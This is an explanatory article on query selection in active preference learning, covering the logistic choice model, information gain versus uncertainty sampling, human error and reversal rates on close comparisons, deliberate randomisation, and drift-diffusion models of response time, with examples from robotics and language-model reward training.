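# Query difficulty in preference learning: informative questions versus easy ones

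## Learning from comparisons: the basic setup

Preference learning is a set of methods that computer systems use to infer what a person wants from the choices they make. The usual question is "which of these two do you prefer?", and in *active* preference learning the system itself picks the two options. It has to be selective because every answer takes someone's time and the number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of options. A menu of 100 dishes gives 4,950 pairs.

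*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from the kitchen table and has to learn how fast its owner would like it to move. The preferred speed is between 0 and 10 m/s, and the robot starts by treating every speed in that range as equally likely. It asks whether the owner would rather see it reach for the plate at 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, because a reliable answer would eliminate half of the possible speeds. But the owner can't see any difference between the two, so the answer is nearly random and the robot learns almost nothing. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a car asks whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph.

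A question can halve the range of possible preferred speeds without being hard to answer. Someone with a preferred speed picks whichever option is nearer to it, so the answer reveals which side of the midpoint the preferred speed is on. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) works this out for options that differ in several dimensions, where a plane halfway between the two options replaces the midpoint. Speeds of 2 and 8 m/s have the same midpoint as 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, so a reliable answer to either question cuts the range at the same place, but 2 and 8 are much easier to tell apart. A system may still ask about 4.9 and 5.1, depending on how it scores its questions and what it assumes about the person answering them.

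### From features to the next question

The learner first needs a description of its options in numbers, known as *features*. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm that carries a utensil across a cluttered workspace. Their features include the distance to the stove, the distance to a person standing nearby, and how directly the utensil points at that person. The learner then assumes that the person's utility for an option (robotics papers usually say "reward") is a weighted sum of its features:

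utility = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

Someone who is nervous about knives puts a large weight on the distance to people, while someone else may care mostly about the stove. The features are the same for everybody, so learning what a person wants means learning that person's weights.

This form can still represent nonlinear preferences. With speed as the only feature, the sum could represent only that faster is better or that slower is better. Adding the square of the speed as a second feature allows the sum to peak at an intermediate speed, such as 3 or 5 m/s, as the plate-fetching robot requires.

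The learner never knows the weights exactly, so it keeps a probability distribution over them. This distribution may start out flat, as in the speed example, or may come from earlier teaching. In the 2020 work of Bıyık and colleagues, the person first steers the robot through the task a few times, and those demonstrations shape the distribution before the questions begin. The learner then poses a *query*, which shows a person two or more options and asks which one they prefer. Two is by far the most common number of options.

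The answer changes the distribution by Bayes' rule. For every candidate set of weights w,

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × probability that a person with weights w gives this answer

where ∝ means "proportional to". This step is the *Bayesian update*. Candidates that made the answer likely gain probability at the expense of candidates that made it unlikely. None of them drops to zero, because the person may have picked the worse option by mistake, and a later answer can bring a discounted candidate back. The resulting distribution seldom has a neat formula, so programs usually represent it by a large random sample of candidate weights.

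The learner then uses the new distribution to score each query it could ask next, and asks the person the one with the highest score. The formula for the score is the *selection rule*, called an "acquisition function" in machine-learning papers. Then the cycle repeats. Most systems plan only one question ahead, because finding the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. Some systems add another step. In *CRED* (2026), the learner also selects the environment in which the robot's two routes run, because the same path can cross different terrain in different environments, which changes the features being compared.

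### The logistic choice model

Most of this is bookkeeping. The exception is the last term in the update, the probability that a person with given weights gives a given answer. That term is the *noise model*, an assumption about how human beings choose, and most of the field makes the same one. Let the *utility gap* g be the difference in value, to the person answering, between the two options of a query. The *logistic choice model* puts the chance of choosing the better option at

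P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βg))

where β, the *rationality coefficient*, expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1 the formula gives:

| Utility gap g | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |

A query in the top row is a *near tie*, meaning that its utility gap is small compared with the noise in the person's answers. These percentages come from the model, and experiments are needed to find out how often real people answer wrongly.

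*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning behind the formula. Each option has a true utility, but the person perceives it with a random disturbance added and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is exactly the logistic formula. If they follow the ordinary bell curve, the result is a slightly different model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Statisticians call the logistic version the Bradley–Terry model, economists call it the logit model, and roboticists often call it Boltzmann rationality.

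At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the chance of an error approaches zero. But β and the gap enter the formula only as a product, so a gap of 0.2 with β = 5 gives the same 73% as a gap of 1 with β = 1. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless person with strong ones. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires a calibration task in which the experimenter already knows the utilities. Without one, researchers commonly set β to 1.

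### The learner's uncertainty and the person's

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a two-way outcome, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. If one of two outcomes has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). A comparison therefore has an entropy of about 0.28 bits when the better option has a 95% chance of being chosen, 0.84 when the chance is 73%, and 0.99 when it is 55%, which is almost the same as a fair coin.

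Every query has two entropies, and the distinction between them is central to this subject. The *learner's uncertainty* is the entropy of the learner's prediction of the answer, made without knowing the person's weights. The *person's uncertainty* is the entropy that would remain if those weights were known exactly, and it comes from noise in the person's choice. Since the learner does not know the weights, it must average the person's uncertainty over all the candidate weights in its distribution.

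The kitchen robot shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose that the owner's utility for a speed is −0.1 times the squared distance from the preferred speed, and that β = 1. The two questions then compare as follows:

| | "4.9 or 5.1 m/s?" | "2 or 8 m/s?" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an owner who prefers 3 m/s picks the better option | 52% | 92% |
| Learner's probability that the preferred speed is below 5 m/s, once the owner has picked the slower option | 52.5% | 88% |
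| Learner's uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Person's uncertainty, averaged over the range | 0.998 bits | 0.39 bits |

Before the owner answers, the learner is as uncertain as possible about the answer in both columns, because the two options are equally likely to win. With 2 and 8 m/s, the answer is hard to predict mainly because the learner does not yet know the preferred speed, and the answer reveals a lot about it. With 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, the answer is hard to predict because the owner chooses almost at random. Knowing the preferred speed would barely help predict the answer, so the answer barely helps the learner find that speed, and the learner's probability moves only from 50% to 52.5%.

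The difficulty of a question also depends on who is answering. An owner who prefers exactly 5 m/s finds 2 and 8 equally bad, so the wide comparison is also a tie for that owner. But its gap is 0.2 or less only for owners whose preferred speed is within about 0.17 m/s of the midpoint. For 4.9 and 5.1, the gap is at most 0.2 for every owner in the range, so even an owner who would like the robot to stand still picks the better option only 55% of the time.

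Bıyık and colleagues make the same contrast in general terms. In one query, the two answers are equally likely whatever the person's weights. The other query splits the candidates into two equal halves, each of which makes a different answer almost certain. A selection rule that scores queries only by the learner's uncertainty gives both the same score, although the first query teaches the learner nothing. Such a rule may therefore pick questions on which the person is very uncertain, and in the speed example it does not favour 2 and 8 over 4.9 and 5.1.

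Kaufmann and colleagues describe systems that train several reward models side by side and select the query with the highest average entropy in the models' predicted answers. Under the logistic choice model, that average is highest where the options are closest in value, so the rule selects the questions that people find hardest. The same mistake can also occur outside preference learning. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) discuss toy classification problems in which a rule of this type repeatedly chose points at the boundary between two categories, where the labels were noisiest. In their account, a good query is one where the learner as a whole cannot predict the answer but each candidate model predicts it with confidence, which means that the candidates disagree. Information gain measures that disagreement by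 subtracting the person's uncertainty from the learner's.

How much of this holds depends on the noise model. Canal and colleagues let the reliability of an answer vary with the distance between the options, but in one version, called "normalized", the distance cancels out and only the position of the midpoint matters. Under that assumption, 4.9 versus 5.1 m/s is as easy as 2 versus 8, and the problem disappears. The assumption is hard to believe for robot speeds. The model in the table may err in the other direction, since it implies that 0 versus 10 m/s would be easier still. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, doubt that more distance always helps. They agree that nearly identical options draw ambiguous answers, but hold that entirely dissimilar ones do too, because the person has no common basis for comparing them. They build this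 assumption about people into their noise model, so that the best query lies at a middling distance.

### Where the problem arises

Much of the work on active questioning comes from robotics because answers there are scarce. One person teaches one robot and has to watch two movements from start to finish for each query, so a few dozen answers are all that anyone can expect. In the user study by Bıyık and colleagues, each participant answered 30 questions per task. If a participant guesses at random on a third of those, at most 20 answers reveal anything about their preferences.

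Survey researchers faced the same difficulty long before roboticists did. Health economists, for example, use discrete choice experiments to estimate the value of a service, asking respondents to choose between alternatives that differ in several attributes. These experiments also use features, weights and a logistic choice model. The main difference is that the researcher often fixes the questionnaire in advance, so a badly chosen comparison reaches everyone who receives that questionnaire.

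Training language models is the largest application. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually with the logistic choice model. The reward model is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, and the comparisons number in the thousands or even millions. Choosing a query now means choosing which pair of responses to send for labelling. *CoAct* (2026) describes an existing rule that selects the pairs whose order the model is least certain about, which is the 4.9-versus-5.1 strategy applied to text.

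It is an open question whether careful selection helps at all in training language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs selected by an uncertainty-based rule, and compared them with models trained on random pairs. The rule improved how often judges preferred the trained model's responses only negligibly, while each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. This is discouraging for active selection in general, but it provides little evidence about hard questions in particular. The rule took the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, and then, among the responses to those prompts, the pairs with the *largest* estimated difference in reward. The labels also came from other models, so no human annotator had to judge a close call.

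## How often people contradict themselves when options are close

The logistic choice model predicts that people contradict themselves more often as the utility gap shrinks, either through an *error* (choosing the option they like less) or a *reversal* (answering the same question differently on another occasion). If someone picks the option they prefer with probability p each time, regardless of earlier answers, then two answers to the same question agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 90% when p is 95%, 61% when p is 73%, and just over 50% when p is 55%. Reversals are therefore more common than errors. For example, someone who errs on 27% of questions reverses on 39%.

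A researcher can count reversals by asking the same question twice. Errors are harder to count, because the researcher has to know which option the person really prefers. Psychologists who study perception can measure which of two sounds is louder, and they established long ago that people make more mistakes, and answer more slowly, as two sounds or lights become more alike. Researchers can't measure preferences with an instrument, so they usually estimate utilities from people's choices. It is then easy to argue in a circle by using those utilities to decide which of the same choices were errors.

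### Curves with the result built in

In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published an experiment in which people accepted or refused bets at poker dice. As the reward rose, players accepted more and more often, rather than switching at one point from always refusing to always accepting. When Mosteller and Nogee plotted the acceptance rate against the difference in utility between betting and refusing, they got an S-shaped curve like the one the logistic choice model predicts.

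The curves illustrate the idea well, but they can't test it. Mosteller and Nogee showed a few hand-picked players and worked out each player's utilities from the offers that left the player indifferent. As they acknowledged, this meant that a utility gap of zero had to line up with an acceptance rate of 50%.

Much later work has a more general version of the same problem. Economists commonly fit a *random utility model*, the family to which the logistic choice model belongs. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, point out that the standard versions assume errors are more likely when the options' utilities are close. An analyst who picks the utilities that best explain a set of choices, and then plots those same choices against those utilities, will therefore find more errors at small gaps.

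Estimating people's utilities from their choices and then plotting those same choices against the estimates can make random choices look like preferences. In a card-betting study published in 2022, economists simulated 93 bettors who each accepted or refused 170 bets at random, with a 50% chance either way. When the economists fitted a utility function to each bettor's full record and plotted the choices against the estimated utility gaps, a regular S-curve appeared. By chance, each bettor had accepted some kinds of bet more often than others, and the fitted utilities reflected these accidental tendencies, so the choices appeared to follow preferences. The curve disappeared when the economists estimated utilities from half of the choices and plotted only the other half.

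### Betting on cards

The same study also applied that split to real people. Of the 96 students who took part, three could not understand the task, which left 93. Each faced 170 bets involving two decks, one red and one black, each with ten cards numbered 1 to 10. In every round, the participant saw one red card, two black cards and a prize, and could pay 10 cents to bet that the next black card would beat the red one.

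Suppose the red card is an 8 and the black cards are a 2 and a 4. Eight black cards remain, and only the 9 and the 10 win, so the chance of winning is 1 in 4. A prize of 40 cents would make the bet fair. If the prize is 24 cents, anyone neutral or averse to risk should pass, but someone who enjoys risk might reasonably bet. Across the rounds, the chance of winning ranged from 12.5% to 100%, and the prize ranged from 50% below the fair amount to 50% above it.

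The cards let the economists separate closeness in value from closeness in the numbers on the screen. If the red card is an 8, a black 7 and a black 2 are equally useless, although 7 is much nearer to 8. People are slower and less accurate when they judge whether 6 is larger than 5 than when they compare 9 with 2. In an ordinary gambling experiment, where bigger numbers mean bigger payoffs, researchers could mistake this perceptual effect for an effect of preference.

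The economists estimated each participant's attitude to risk from the odd-numbered rounds and used it to compute utility gaps for the even-numbered rounds, then did the reverse. They counted a choice as an error if it went against the estimated utilities. Participants made errors in 27% of rounds on average, with individuals ranging from 10% to 44%. As predicted, the error rate was close to 50% where the estimated gap was near zero and fell gradually to almost nothing at the largest gaps. A 1% increase in the utility gap raised the probability of a correct choice by 0.18% on average.

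The gap in the participant's own utility explained choices better than the gap in expected money, which ignores attitudes to risk. For expected money, the corresponding increase was 0.12%, and acceptance rates did not rise steadily with expected value. The distance between the numbers on the cards had no significant effect on choices once the analysis included the utility gap. These results held when the economists tried a different utility function and a different model of the noise.

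Response times gave a separate check on the estimated utilities, because the estimates didn't use them. Participants averaged about two seconds per decision. They were slowest when the utility gap was near zero and faster as it grew in either direction. Response times showed no such pattern when plotted against gaps in expected money. Card numbers did have a small effect on response times, since participants decided faster when the numbers on the red card and the latest black card were far apart.

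Splitting the rounds rules out the illusion in the simulation, but the utilities are still estimates. If the economists slightly mismeasure the risk aversion of a perfectly consistent bettor, the estimated gap will have the wrong sign mostly where the true gap is small, so this bettor will also seem to err near indifference. Some of the 27% is probably measurement error of this kind. Removing it requires a task in which the experimenter knows the right answer.

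### Lines of known length

In *Stochastic choice and imperfect judgments of line lengths*, Duffy and Smith (2023) paid people according to the length of the line they chose. A line of 120 pixels earned nothing, and one of 320 pixels earned $20 in some rounds and $10 in others, so everyone had a reason to choose the longer line. The 119 participants could view only one line at a time but could switch back and forth for as long as they liked. Each judged 60 pairs twice, giving 238 answers per pair.

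Here is how often they chose the longer line, for three lengths of that line. The last column gives the predictions of the logistic choice model with β set to 0.15 per pixel, which fits the middle column.

| Difference | Longer line 160 pixels | Longer line 240 pixels | Longer line 320 pixels | Logistic model, β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 55.5% | 50.8% | 49.2% | 53.7% |
| 5 pixels | 76.1% | 69.3% | 69.3% | 67.9% |
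| 10 pixels | 89.5% | 79.4% | 78.2% | 81.8% |
| 15 pixels | 95.8% | 91.6% | 84.0% | 90.5% |
| 20 pixels | 98.3% | 95.0% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| 40 pixels | 100% | 99.6% | 97.1% | 99.8% |

A single value of β reproduces the middle column to within three percentage points. This time the reasoning isn't circular, because the gap between the options is measured with a ruler. Duffy and Smith also compared the logistic model with the bell-curve version, and the logistic model fitted better in 17 of 18 specifications. When they ran the same comparison on simulated data, they identified the true type of noise at least 92% of the time.

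But people misjudged a 10-pixel difference about twice as often in the column with the longest lines as in the column with the shortest, although the difference was worth the same amount of money in every column. The noise in their judgments grew with the lengths they were judging. Even in this simple task, the error rate depended on more than the gap, which the logistic choice model with a fixed β does not allow for.

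Higher pay did not make participants more accurate either. They switched between the lines more often in the $20 rounds, which suggests that they were trying harder. At least in this task, errors on close pairs were not due to a lack of effort that higher pay could fix. Participants also took longer on close pairs, with each extra pixel of difference in length cutting response time by about 0.13 seconds. Wrong choices took longer than right ones even after allowing for that difference, although this effect faded as the session went on.

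The experiment included 56 sets of three lines in which participants compared every pair. In 54 of these sets, they judged the pair with the largest difference in length correctly at least as often as either of the other pairs. The two exceptions are consistent with errors that depend only on the difference in length, since the median was also 54 when Duffy and Smith simulated the experiment with such errors.

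Participants wanted the longer line only because it paid more, and they made mistakes because they misperceived or misremembered the lengths. The experiment shows what errors look like when the experimenter knows the exact difference between the options, but it doesn't show how much more someone must like one robot movement or paragraph of text than another before their answers become reliable.

### Comparisons that train learning systems

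The measurements from preference learning are rougher, but they involve the questions that learning systems ask. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot walking, with a reference video of the ideal posture above each pair. The participants picked the clip that came closer to the ideal or answered "Can't decide". The clips differed in the height and tilt of the robot's body, and *DAPPER* defines the gap between two clips as the difference between their distances from the ideal.

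At the smallest gaps, participants could not decide on about 60% of pairs. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, whatever the size of the gap. If they had guessed on the undecided pairs, about 62% of all their answers at the smallest gaps would have been right. Everyone could decide on every pair only when the gap exceeded 0.4 on the researchers' scale. The largest possible gap between these clips is about 0.57 by the researchers' formula, so the pairs that everyone could decide on compared a clip near the ideal with one of the worst.

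In this experiment, clips with a small gap can still look different. The ideal body height was 45 cm, so a robot walking at 37 cm and another at 53 cm are equally far from the ideal. A viewer can easily tell them apart but has no reason to pick one.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in three simulated tasks: turning a dial, using a hammer, and walking. Participants compared pairs of clips whose task scores differed by a large, medium or small amount, and could skip a pair if they saw no clear winner. As the difference shrank, they skipped more pairs and were less accurate on the ones they answered.

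In the same work, people labelled pairs of clips for the walking task that were chosen by one of two rules. One rule picked pairs that several reward models disagreed about. People gave an answer for only 53% of these pairs, and a third of the answers contradicted the task's score. With the other rule, which favoured clearly different clips, they answered 63% and contradicted the score on 13%. These are averages over three runs of 100 queries each.

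In both robot studies, participants judged which clip better met a standard that someone else had set, either a reference video or a scoring function. Errors can therefore be counted, but the studies don't cover the case where people are unsure what they themselves want.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closer to that case. Its participants compared pairs of chatbot responses to questions that they had asked ChatGPT in their own lives, and said whether the better one was "slightly" or "much" better. Ten of them came back after three days and judged 75 of the comparisons again, without seeing their earlier answers:

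| First answer | Preferred the same response three days later |
|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

If every mismatch is a reversal, the formula at the start of this section turns these rates into a 71% chance of picking the better response when the preference is slight and an 85% chance when it is strong. Both figures may be a little low, because a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as a mismatch.

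The table fits the general pattern but is weak evidence for it. The two rates differ by 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so chance could easily produce a difference that large. The answers also come from only ten people, so one erratic participant could noticeably shift either rate.

The 73.9% figure may be more surprising. People who called one response "much better" failed to prefer it again about a quarter of the time, whereas people who compared lines 40 pixels apart were almost never wrong. "Much better" may often describe a modest gap. Some of the mismatches may instead be *lapses*, wrong or random answers that do not depend on the utility gap, such as those caused by inattention. People may also have changed their minds in three days. The data cannot separate these explanations. To reduce the inconsistency, the researchers trained and tested their model on only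 the strong preferences.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports a similar check across people, using a much larger dataset. The dataset, HelpSteer3, is a public collection of comparisons between language-model responses in which several annotators judge each pair and rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. The paper compares each annotator's vote with the others' votes on the same pair, wherever those others all favoured the same response. The vote agreed with the others in 96.35% of 3,236 cases where their average strength was 1.5 or less, and in all 3,929 cases where it was higher.

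The pattern is again in the expected direction, with all the disagreement among the weak preferences. But the agreement rates are weak evidence of how reliable annotators are in general, because the audit leaves out every case in which the other annotators disagreed, and those are presumably the hardest comparisons. Perfect agreement on nearly 4,000 human judgments is also suspicious. If the makers of the dataset had removed comparisons on which annotators' ratings lay more than two points apart, that alone would guarantee 100% agreement at the higher strengths. Disagreement between two annotators also doesn't show that either contradicted themselves, since they may want different things.

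On Chatbot Arena, visitors read answers from two language models and vote for the one they prefer or declare a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among those whose win rates were within 10 percentage points of even. Across all the pairs, tie rates fell as the winning margin grew (a correlation of −0.575).

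Ties nearly double when two models are evenly matched, so at least some of these models seem to produce answers that individual visitors find hard to tell apart. Two models could also each win half of their votes if every visitor had a strong opinion and those opinions were evenly divided, but then ties would have no reason to increase.

These studies measure closeness differently, using estimated utilities, pixels, distance from a reference video, a task score, the annotators' own ratings or the votes of a crowd. By every measure, answers become less reliable, or ties more frequent, as the options get closer. That agreement is more convincing than any single result from preference learning, where the samples can be as small as five people judging robots or ten people repeating their answers. This general trend is about as secure as findings on human choice get, but the error rate for a given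 kind of question is less certain, and a designer who needs it will have to measure it.

### Choosing at random on purpose

One account of inconsistent answers holds that people often randomise deliberately, rather than trying to pick the better option and sometimes failing. Someone unsure whether to choose a safe gamble or a risky one may prefer a 50–50 chance of getting either to settling on one. If the question is repeated, they can create that mixture by varying their answers. A learner that treats the less frequent answer as a mistake would then misunderstand what the person wants, and asking more carefully would not make the answers more consistent.

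Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva made the best-known case for this account in 2017. Their 80 participants chose between two lotteries at a time, and the same pairs returned several times, spaced apart. Each pair also appeared once with the option of paying for a coin flip to decide, and some participants paid. Agranov and Ortoleva argued that differences in expected utility did little to explain who was inconsistent and when. If they are right, that is a serious problem for the view that errors depend on the size of those differences.

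Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed those data and found a flaw in the design. The lottery pairs were either "hard", with tiny utility gaps, or "easy", with very large ones. The original analysis included these labels alongside the utility gap. Because the labels already carried nearly all the information about the gap, the gap itself appeared to have no effect.

They then ran their own experiment with 57 lottery pairs. They used 20 pairs to estimate each person's utilities and the other 37 to test the predictions, which avoided the circularity described earlier. Most of the test pairs had gaps of intermediate size. Across all 37, people contradicted themselves more often when the gap was smaller. When they restricted the analysis to the seven pairs from the 2017 experiment, the gap no longer had an effect separate from the hard and easy labels, just as in the original data.

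When offered the chance to randomise, people take it mostly when they are nearly indifferent between the options. In a second experiment, participants could let a coin toss decide between two lotteries. Some pairs were repeated with every prize halved, which also shrank the gap between the lotteries, and participants chose the coin more often for those pairs. This complicates the interpretation of earlier work, because if a small gap causes both inconsistent answers and an interest in coin tosses, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

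In a third experiment, people had to pay a very small amount to use the coin. They did so only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of the 221 participants never did. I would not rely too heavily on this result.

People who want to randomise can do so for free by varying their answers when a question is repeated, so refusing to pay for a coin flip may show only that their wish to randomise is weak.

In their first experiment, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested more directly whether people contradict themselves in order to get a mixture they like. Besides answering repeated questions, participants could ask for a mixture of the two lotteries at no cost. The two tasks were matched so that a person's repeated answers could reproduce the requested mixture exactly. If people were contradicting themselves to get that mixture, someone who asked for an even one should have chosen each lottery about equally often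 when the question was repeated. Instead, the requested and chosen proportions differed, and the difference was statistically significant. Some people do like to leave a close decision to chance, but that preference does not explain how often they contradict themselves when they aren't offered a mixture.

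## How long close choices take

In both the card-betting study and the line experiment, people took longer over close choices and made more mistakes on them. The *drift-diffusion model* explains both effects with one mechanism, and it contains the logistic choice model.

### Evidence that builds up to a threshold

In the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them strongly enough. Psychologists first applied the idea to perception, where the evidence comes through the senses. When people choose by preference, the evidence has to come from their own thoughts and memories. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* (Navarro-Martinez, Loomes and colleagues, 2018) develops a related model, with the example of a choice between a certain payment of 30 and an 80% chance of 40. The person calls up many different impressions of what those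 sums are worth, one after another, some favouring the certain payment and others the gamble.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version of the drift-diffusion model with three steps:

1. The person takes in the question. This uses up some *non-decision time* but produces no evidence yet.
2. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, which is the utility gap between the options. Random noise pushes it up and down along the way.
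3. If the evidence reaches +a, the person picks the better option. If it reaches −a first, the person picks the worse one.

The threshold a represents caution, since a person with a higher threshold waits for more evidence. Two formulas follow:

P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is roughly equal to its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. At an exact tie, the mean time is a². The time units below are arbitrary:

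| Utility gap v | Correct, a = 1 | Mean time, a = 1 | Correct, a = 2 | Mean time, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 | 69% | 3.80 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

With the threshold a = 1, a near tie takes twice as long as an easy question, and the answer is right only 60% of the time, not much better than chance. Doubling the threshold, which makes the decision more cautious, raises accuracy to only 69% and takes almost four times as long.

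The first formula is the logistic choice model with β = 2a. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) points out that the match is exact if one looks only at choices. A higher rationality coefficient β then means that a person waits for more evidence before choosing. In this model, response times can also separate caution from strength of preference, which choices alone cannot do. Someone with a = 2 and a gap of 0.5 is right 88% of the time, the same as someone with a = 1 and a gap of 1, but takes four times as long.

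For the first formula, the evidence at any time t follows a bell curve with mean vt and variance t. The height of that curve at +a, divided by its height at −a, is exp(2av). This ratio gives the odds of choosing the better option, which can then be converted to a probability. (The person must also not have reached a threshold earlier, but by symmetry this changes both heights by the same factor.) For the second formula, the evidence at the moment of decision is either +a or −a, so its average is a times the difference between the two choice probabilities, or a × tanh(av). Since evidence grows by v per unit of time on average, dividing by v gives the mean time.

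### Choices about risk, delay and fairness

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, examined response times in four sets of choices about money:

| | Risk, adaptive | Risk, fixed | Delay | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 39 | 41 | 30 |
| Questions per person | 30 | 138, each asked twice | 108, each asked twice | 120 |
| Time limit | none | none | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |

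In the risk experiments, people chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble. In the delay experiment, they chose between $25 now and a larger sum, up to $54, in 7 to 200 days. In the fairness experiment, they could split money with a stranger more equally or take more for themselves.

Konovalov and Krajbich used each person's choices to estimate a number for the relevant preference, such as how steeply the person discounted delayed money. They also calculated the value of that number that would make someone indifferent between the options in each question. In their formula, a delayed sum is worth amount / (1 + rate × days) today, so someone with a rate of 0.02 would be indifferent between $25 today and $50 in 50 days. The further a person's rate is from 0.02, the less close that choice is for them.

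These estimates did not use response times, yet in all four datasets response times peaked at indifference and fell on either side. Very slow answers occurred almost only near indifference, while quick ones occurred everywhere. A slow answer is therefore better evidence of a close choice than a quick answer is of an easy one.

In two of the experiments, people answered every question twice, which allows a check that does not depend on estimated preferences. In the delay experiment, people spent a median of 1.36 seconds on choices they later reversed and 1.17 seconds on choices they later repeated. In the fixed risk experiment, the medians were 2.36 and 1.4 seconds. The difference may be smaller in the delay experiment because its three-second limit cut off the slowest decisions, although the questions were also of a different kind.

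The adaptive risk experiment is the most like active preference learning, because each answer determined the next question. As it went on, the questions moved closer to each person's point of indifference, which should have slowed people down. But people also get faster with practice, which works against that slowing. A designer of an adaptive questionnaire who looks only at average response times could therefore miss that the questions are getting harder.

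### Going back and forth between two texts

The decisions in those experiments took one to three seconds on average, and Konovalov and Krajbich caution that the results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions. Comparing two chatbot responses is one such decision. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that the standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times, so timing data for these comparisons are scarce.

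*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed record. In the study, 300 crowdworkers compared pairs of responses in which all the text was blurry except where the mouse pointed, so the mouse's path showed what each person read and for how long. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

In about 18% of judgments, the annotator went back and forth between the two responses. Annotators who disagreed about which response was better did this more often, and they also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Both results are consistent with close comparisons making people hesitate. But the difference in speed is only 7%, and annotators can also disagree because they want different things.

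Re-reading in general, however, was associated with *agreement*. Annotators returned to some part of the text in 54% of judgments, most often to the response they ended up choosing. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check. Extra reading time can therefore come from either indecision or careful confirmation, and total time alone cannot distinguish them.

### Why wrong answers can be slower

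In the derivation of the choice formula, the time t cancels out of the odds, so the simple drift-diffusion model predicts that slow answers to a given question are exactly as accurate as fast ones. But in practice, errors are often slower than correct answers, as they were in Duffy and Smith's experiment. Konovalov and Krajbich found that slow choices were more likely to contradict a person's estimated preferences, and that people were more likely to reverse them later, even when the estimated difference in value was the same.

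Part of the reason may be that researchers can't measure difficulty perfectly. The same question can be harder for the same person on one occasion than on another, and people answer more slowly and make more errors on the harder occasions. People may also start with a leaning towards the kind of option they usually prefer, such as the gamble. They need more evidence to choose against that leaning, so the decision takes longer.

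Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, offer an explanation based on what the person knows at the start. A constant threshold makes sense for someone who knows the size of the utility gap and only has to find out which option is better. If the evidence is still near zero after a long time, this person attributes it to noise and keeps thinking. But people usually don't know the size of the gap either. For them, a long stretch of inconclusive evidence suggests that the options are about equally good, so they would lose little utility by choosing the wrong one. More thinking is also less likely to change their minds. If they value the time that thinking takes, they should accept weaker evidence as time passes, with the best threshold falling towards zero.

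A lower threshold means less reliable answers. With a gap of 1, someone who decides when the threshold is 1 has an 88% chance of being right. The chance is 73% if the threshold has fallen to 0.5, and 62% if it has fallen to 0.25. Thinking longer still adds information, but the decisions that take longest are mostly those where the evidence was weak. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this selection effect outweighs the added information on average, provided the person has accurate expectations about how large the gaps tend to be.

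They also fitted thresholds to data from an earlier choice experiment, and an approximation to their optimal threshold described more participants than a constant one did. Other evidence is mixed. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) reports that most participants lowered their thresholds over time in a task about detecting a canoe's movement, but it also cites work in which constant thresholds fitted most people better.

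The pattern can reverse when people are rewarded for speed. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), an earlier version of the same work, cites experiments with such rewards in which slower answers were more accurate. Crowdworkers who earn a fixed amount per comparison have a similar reason to hurry, so it would be risky to assume that their slowest answers are their least accurate.

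### What else affects response times

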